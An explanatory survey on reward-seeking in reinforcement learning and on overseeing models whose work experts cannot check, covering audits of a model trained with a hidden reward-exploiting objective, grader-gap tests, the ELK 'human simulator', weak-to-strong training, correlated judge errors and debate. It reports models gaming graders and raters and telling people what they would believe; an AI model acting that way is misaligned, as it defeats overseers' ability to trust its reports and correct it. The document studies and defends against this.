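The usual way to stop a model from learning a shortcut is to train it on more varied examples, so that the shortcut stops working. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward.

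If a developer runs 10,000 training episodes across 10 environments, the model gets 1,000 episodes in each, enough to learn a trick that works only there. Across 1,000 environments, it gets 10 episodes in each, so it has little chance to learn any local trick. Working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes either way. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, enough variety in training can similarly make reasoning about reward dominant, even if the model rarely does it at the start.

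Doing the task as the developer intended also works in every environment, so variety should favour that strategy too. But a model that follows the grader scores higher wherever the grader rewards something other than the intended behaviour, and more variety does not help if each new environment has a flawed grader of its own. A developer who adds environments should therefore check how often the grader's verdict differs from the ground truth in each one.

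### Test the auditors with a planted answer

Developers can test auditors, as they can test probes, by planting something for them to find. In 2025, Anthropic gave auditors a model with a hidden objective. Its researchers first trained the model on documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, so it had learned a more general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

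Four teams who did not know about the objective or the training then investigated the model. Three found the hidden objective, using methods such as searching the training data, examining the model's internal activity and prompting it in unusual ways. The team that failed could query the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data.

This suggests that access matters, but one team's failure is weak evidence, because that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The planted objective may also have been easier to find than a natural one, because the training data contained documents that described it. There would be no such documents to find if a model had picked up reward-seeking from ordinary training. The teams audited only a model with a planted objective, so the exercise could not measure how often auditors raise false alarms. A developer who repeats it should include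 a model without a planted objective and not tell the auditors which is which.

### Which test to use

The choice of test depends on what the auditor can do with the model.

| Access | Test | What a large effect would show | What could explain no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Add right and wrong opinions to the same cases | The model's answers depend on stated opinions | The model ignores opinions, or it recognised the test |
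| Queries, plus answers that do not depend on the overseer | Check cases the overseer got wrong | The model repeats the overseer's errors | The model avoids those errors, or the sample contained few predictable ones |
| Permission to train copies | Give two copies opposite beliefs about the grader | The model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards | The model ignores the grader, or the new belief did not come up during the task |
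| Checkpoints from training | Repeat either of the tests that change a belief or opinion at each checkpoint | Training changed how much the model follows the overseer | Training had no effect, or the change came before the earliest checkpoint |
| Training data | Search for cues and for text about graders | The model had the chance to learn from them | The data are clean, or the search missed the cue |

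An auditor who can only query the model should first measure how often its answers change when the same question is repeated without any cue. Suppose 6% of answers change on a repeat, and 15% change when the auditor adds a wrong opinion. The opinion accounts for about 9 percentage points. The auditor should use equal numbers of right and wrong opinions, with and without reasons, and attribute some to a source that could not know the answer. If the model accepts right and wrong opinions equally often, it is following the overseer. If it accepts neither, it may be giving its own best estimate of the truth, or it may be failing to use even correct information from others. Its accuracy when no opinion is given will help show which.

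Checking cases that the overseer got wrong avoids the problem of suspicion, because the prompt contains nothing unusual. The auditor should also compare the model with one that did not learn from this overseer, because some questions mislead everyone. If both models make the overseer's mistakes equally often, the mistakes may come from the questions rather than the training.

An auditor who can train copies of the model can get a first estimate from two copies instead of 36, using one style choice and a conflict between the grader and users. A second pair that leaves out the grader would show whether the model follows whichever authority it has read about. Before trusting a gap of zero, the auditor should ask the copies what the grader prefers and check that this belief also comes up when they do the tasks. Højmark and colleagues found that their models could often answer questions about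 the new belief but failed to use it in tasks, so the researchers had to change the training to make the belief more prominent.

The tests can disagree for different reasons. A model that ignores a grader's preference in its prompt but follows the same preference after training may have recognised the prompt as a test. A model that follows opinions in its prompt but has no grader gap may be deferring to the people it talks to, in which case hiding their opinions until it has answered could be enough. Unlike the other measures, the grader gap doesn't require the auditor to know the right answer to any of the tasks.

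## Oversee work that no expert can check

Most tests of what a model follows need cases where the auditor knows the expert is wrong. The grader gap is an exception, but it measures only whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader, not whether an answer is true. If a model writes a proof or a safety argument that no expert can check, we may be unable to tell whether it is reporting the truth or what experts would accept.

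Researchers often study this situation with problems that specialists can check. Non-specialists judge the model's answers, and specialists provide the correct ones. This setup is usually called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. An oversight method that fails here will probably fail on harder work too. Success is weaker evidence, because the method may stop working once models overtake the specialists.

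### What the model knows and what a person would conclude

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses an imaginary vault, where a camera watches a diamond, to illustrate the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A thief might steal the diamond and put a screen showing a film of the untouched room in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft internally, even though it forecasts a normal picture.

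The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which states what the predictor represents, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
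| A thief takes it behind a screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters get a perfect score on them. If the third case ends up in the training data, people will wrongly label it "yes", and the human simulator will score higher. Because this error is predictable, training rewards the reporter for copying it.

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would produce a direct translator, and received 197 proposals. One relies on continuity. In a hypothetical series of ten thefts, the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and by the tenth theft it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, so a direct translator's answers about them are almost the same. A human simulator's answer changes abruptly, from "the diamond is gone" in the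 first nine thefts to "the diamond is there" in the tenth. The developer could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the list but reverses the sentence's meaning. A direct translator's answers would then also change sharply, and the penalty could favour the human simulator.

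The Alignment Research Center found a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. These counterexamples are imagined worst cases rather than observed failures, and some may not be computationally feasible. They show that the methods aren't guaranteed to work, but not that they would fail on a real model. There is some evidence that models contain knowledge they do not report. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's internal activity predicted whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading. But researchers check such signals on statements whose truth they know, and on other statements the signal might follow what people would believe.

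### How far students copy a weaker supervisor

If people know less than the models they train, the models will learn from labels that contain many errors. Since 2023, researchers have imitated this by training a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker model, the supervisor. In the first experiment, students did better than their supervisors but still repeated many of the supervisors' errors. Rough figures from its charts for language tasks show how much those errors mattered.

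| | Share of questions | Student wrong on | Contribution to the student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 60% | 10% of these | 6 points |
| Supervisor wrong | 40% | 70% of these | 28 points |
| All questions | 100% | 34% | 34 points |

The student was right 66% of the time and its supervisor 60%. The student got 34% of the questions wrong, and on 28% of all questions it made the same mistake as the supervisor. Copying may not have caused all of these shared mistakes, because some questions are hard for both models and the student might have missed them even with perfect labels. Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But students copied heavily in a version of the experiment where the supervisor's errors were easy to predict.

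To tell whether a student model is copying its overseer or finding the task hard, researchers also need to train the same student on correct labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 language tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
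| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

Training the student on the supervisor's labels closed 46% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student could reach with correct labels. The most informative questions are those the supervisor got wrong but the same student model got right when trained on correct labels. The student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9% of these correctly. It most likely missed the rest because it copied the supervisor's errors, but two training runs can also differ by chance.

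The student learned some correct answers from its supervisor. It got 42.2% of the questions right that the supervisor had answered correctly and a student trained on correct labels had not. Students also gained more when they and their supervisors initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy.

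A developer can measure how often a student disagrees with its supervisor without knowing any correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an inequality that connects this disagreement, called misfit, with accuracy:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The correction term ε is zero only under ideal conditions. If ε is small, a student that disagrees more with its labels has improved more, and one that copies every label has not improved at all. But without correct answers, the developer cannot tell whether ε is small. A student that disagrees with 10% of its labels may have corrected an error each time or made a new one each time.

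*Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that even unlimited unlabelled data may not show whether a student model has improved on its supervisor. In its example, two possible truths are consistent with everything the developer can observe. Under one, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 3 units lower than the supervisor's. Under the other, its error is 1 unit higher. Without correct labels, no method can be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at telling whether the student improved. The paper also finds that a developer may need only a modest number of correct labels to choose between supervisors. That number depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student. The proofs cover linear learners, so they are only a guide to what happens when developers retrain a whole language model.

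Real supervisors often make systematic errors, for example about one demographic group. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies this case and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. This should help if the student is less confident in the errors it copied than in its correct answers. It could backfire if the supervisor's errors follow a simple rule, because the student may have learned to apply that rule with high confidence.

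### People who checked the model and trusted it more

People who oversee a model also form an opinion of how good it is, which can affect how they judge a particular answer. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a less hopeful explanation, that participants may have answered a question themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they did not.

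Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 30, including 10 that the model gets wrong. If the person answers those 30 and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they will get 85 right without having found a flaw in any of the model's arguments. This strategy adds nothing if a later model knows everything the person knows.

The transcripts fit this explanation for MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. However, people probably ask more about difficult questions, so the pattern does not show that questioning the model was useless. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in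 full, where few people would have known the answer already.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own with questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first gave their own estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

| | Conversation with the model | Online research |
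|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192 | 106 |
| Questions for each participant | 4 | 48 |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of participants without extra help | 69% | 74% |
| Accuracy of participants with extra help | 73% | 73% |
| Extra help | The model's arguments for both answers | The model's suggestions for what to research |

Participants in both experiments did no better than they would have by always accepting the model's answer. The extra help made no significant difference to overall accuracy. In the second experiment, the first 67 participants did slightly worse with the research suggestions, but the remaining 39 did not.

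In the conversation experiment, the researchers chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was wrong on exactly one of each participant's four questions, for a total of 192 mistakes. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of these cases. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had gotten the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies, so questioning exposed or overcame roughly a fifth of the mistakes.

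Participants who had read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. These participants also moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall. Reading both sides may have made them more sceptical without making them much better at telling when to be sceptical.

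In the research experiment, participants spent about 20 minutes checking each answer online. Their confidence in the model's answer rose when they read it and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed the model's answer and concluded that it must be right.

People can reasonably become more confident in an answer after searching for problems and finding none, but their average confidence in wrong answers should not rise. Suppose a person starts out 75% confident that an answer is right, and a search finds a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. Confidence should rise to 79% if the search finds nothing and drop to 13% if it finds a contradiction. Averaged over all the wrong answers, it should fall from 75% to about 66%. The rise that Recchia and colleagues observed therefore suggests that people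 gave too much weight to evidence that agreed with the model. However, this result is based on only 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and experts might do better than these participants, who were working outside their own fields.

The research suggestions were also poor. Specialists judged only 39% of the suggestions for those 12 questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Someone who follows a model's advice on how to check the model may look in the wrong places.

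### Score judges on the flaw they find

A judge can reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason, and on a question with two possible answers, even a guess is right half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *FindTheFlaws* that tests of oversight should check whether the judge found the actual flaw. For example, a judge who relies on wrong answers tending to be longer will do well only until the model starts to write short wrong answers.

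They assembled correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on most of the flaws. On one set of difficult medical questions, the best model identified the flaw in 80% of flawed solutions, and a single clinician did so in 34%. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at deciding whether a solution was correct, but worse at explaining what was wrong with it.

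The hardest set contained arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program but gave the wrong reasons. The best model found the flaw in 40% of them, and a human expert found it in 26%. A developer who checked only verdicts would have accepted all of them. The low scores may partly reflect ambiguity, since programmers often disagreed about what the flaw was, and a Claude model decided whether two descriptions of a flaw matched.

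A developer can apply this idea to work that nobody can fully check by planting flaws in it and asking judges to say exactly what is wrong. The planted flaws should vary in difficulty so the developer can see where the judges begin to miss them. But a good score only shows that the judges can catch the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant.

### Why more judges may not help

Hospitals and courts use several judges because one person's mistake may not be another's. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or when all three are:

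3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one judge. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as one judge. The middle row below shows the case where all three judges are wrong together on 10% of questions and their other errors are independent.

| Errors | One judge | Three judges | Eleven judges |
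|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| Half shared | 20% | 13.1% | 10.0% |
| Identical | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, adding judges cannot bring the error rate below 10%. Checking how often the judges agree would not reveal the problem, because they agree completely on the questions they all get wrong. *Accuracy Is Not Value* makes the same point about supervisors, whose disagreements contain no information about an error they all make.

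Goel and colleagues found that AI models share errors. They measured how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. If two models were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82% by chance. If they match on 91% instead, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The researchers' actual measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

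They applied it to 130 models and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar errors. The study did not establish the cause, but slightly harder questions did not explain the trend. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may have changed. For now, a developer should not assume that models from three companies are three independent judges.

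Shared errors also affect grades. In another experiment, nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its grade, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

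A judge that holds a false belief will mark an answer containing the same belief as correct, whoever wrote it. Deleting the models' names prevents the favouritism that Betley and colleagues found, but it would not remove this bias.

A developer can measure how much judges' mistakes overlap on questions with known answers, then choose judges whose mistakes differ, even if one is a little less accurate. In the table above, three independent judges do almost as well as eleven that share half their errors. It may also help to give judges different evidence. One could read the argument while another runs the code, so that a misleading sentence in the argument cannot affect both.

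### Debate when some human answers are wrong

In a debate, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges them. The hope is that the judge will recognise a flaw when a debater points it out, even if they could not have found it alone. Earlier experiments found that judges reached more accurate verdicts after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This is a weak baseline, because a real adviser would usually be right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with advice from a leading model that chose which side to argue.

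Debate also depends on the judge answering the smaller questions correctly. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposes a way to tolerate some errors without knowing where they are. Suppose people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total, with answers of his own. If Alice can still win, her argument does not depend on any small set of human answers that might be wrong.

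For example, Alice might argue that a program is safe because a person has confirmed that one function cannot fail. If Bob rejects that answer, her argument fails. If she has several arguments that rely on different answers, Bob may not be able to reject enough answers to defeat them all. To stop Bob from rejecting too many, the developer can save a copy of him before the debate, show it a random sample of questions and count how many answers it would reject.

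It is hard to decide which questions to count. Suppose the total is a million ordinary questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may reject 10,000. A debate about a new safety method may depend on 50 unusual questions, and all of them could be among the 10,000. Bob could then defeat any claim, true or false. The developer could instead count only the questions that come up in debates, which are easy to record. But then the method assumes that people are right about 99% of those unusual questions, which is much harder to believe.

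Measuring ε is difficult because there is again no answer key. Irving suggests having larger teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions. If such a team checked 300 randomly chosen answers and found no errors, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate of errors the team can detect is below about 1%. The check would miss errors that the team shares with the original judges. Irving also suggests raising ε until the debates stop making useful progress and then lowering it a little, although this bases the limit on what is practical rather than what is safe. The proposal is theoretical, and its main result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

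### Work out what the evaluator believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes correcting for evaluators' mistakes by modelling what they believed when they gave a rating. Its example is the simulated robotic hand that earned approval by moving between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Normal training rewards what the hand did, but a developer who knows that the rater thought the hand had grasped the object can reward grasping instead.

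In the mathematics, a rating is a sum over features of the behaviour:

rating = sum of (how far the rater believes the feature is present × how much the rater values it)

Suppose grasping is the only feature that matters and is worth 1 point. The rater mistakenly believes that the hand has grasped the object and gives the hand 1 point. A developer who knows what the rater believes can infer that a grasp is worth 1 point, then correct the score to 0 because the hand did not grasp anything.

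This works only if raters recognise each feature that matters at least some of the time. If no rater ever notices a certain kind of flaw, the ratings contain no information about how bad it is. The correction can repair misunderstandings that the developer can describe, but it cannot account for flaws that everyone misses.

The developer also needs a way to find out what raters believe. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a capable model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable checkpoint that might misunderstand the same things raters do. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and nobody has tested the whole proposal. Something like the human simulator would be useful here, because it would predict what people believe so that the developer could correct for it.

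Part of the idea is easy to apply. If raters see only a flat video, the developer can train the reward model on the same video instead of the full record of what the hand did. The reward model then cannot learn to reward details the raters never saw.

Harris and colleagues' method, which describes the grader in each training prompt, also depends on knowing how the overseer goes wrong. In another experiment, they trained a small Llama model on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant. When each training prompt stated the slant and the test prompt asked for no bias, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without these descriptions. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the descriptions prevented a little less than half of the drop. The grader came from the same family of models that wrote the articles, which may have affected the scores.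 Harris and colleagues could describe the slant because they had created it, but a developer cannot describe an error that nobody has noticed.

### Save the answers until experts learn the truth

Some questions that no expert can answer today will have answers later. A drug trial will finish, an engineer will build a design, or a mathematician will find a proof. The developer can save the experts' predictions and the model's answers now, then compare both with the truth when it is known. Unlike debate and belief modelling, this can expose an error that every expert shared.

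The most informative test questions are those on which the experts turn out to be wrong. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is a poor test question because most mathematicians have long expected it to be true, so a model could answer "true" just by repeating their opinion.

Suppose a developer saves the model's and the experts' answers to 400 questions. A year later, the correct answers to 100 of the questions are known, and the experts were wrong on 20 of those. If the model was right on 5 of those 20, its success rate on them is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 49%. The developer would need many more questions and a comparison model that did not learn from these experts.

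The developer must also save a copy of the model, because a later version may have read the answers during training. Questions that resolve within a year may be easier than those that take decades, so a model that answers them correctly may still get the longer-term ones wrong. Some questions may never resolve safely. For example, if a model says that a powerful system will not try to escape human control, waiting to find out could be disastrous.

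### Which safeguards from trials carry over

Blinding works well in a medical trial because the assessor can usually see whether a wound has healed and only needs protection from knowledge that would bias the judgement. When someone judges a proof they cannot follow, hiding the model's name removes one source of bias but does not help them find the mistake. Blinding every judge also does not fill a gap in knowledge that they all share.

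| Safeguard | Does it carry over? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep experts' opinions out of the task | Yes | Writers may reveal what they expect even if nobody knows the answer |
| Replace judgement with a measurement | Where one exists | Running a program shows whether it works on the tests, not whether it is safe |
| Hide who wrote the answer | Yes | It does not remove errors that judges share with the model |
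| Record a judgement before revealing the model's | Yes | Non-experts' first judgements may be close to guesses |
| Add more assessors | Only if their errors differ | Agreement can mean that they share a mistake |
| Check whether the blinding held | Yes | Judges may predict the model's answer without any cue |
| Save the materials before anyone knows the outcome | Yes, if there will be an outcome | Some questions never resolve |
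| Vary what the writers expect | In part | It measures the effect of their belief, but not the effect of an unknown truth |

In the conversation experiment, participants were right only 55% of the time before they talked to the model. Their initial answers could be used to measure how far they later moved towards the model, but were too inaccurate to correct the model.

Judges can also undo blinding by guessing what the model would say. If they know that the model is usually right, they may favour that answer without having seen it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. The evaluator knows what the model will claim, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is so often right about other things. To check for this problem, a developer can ask judges what they think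 the model would answer, and how sure they are, before they see any arguments. If their verdicts follow those guesses even on test questions where the guesses are wrong, hiding the model's answer has not protected their judgement.
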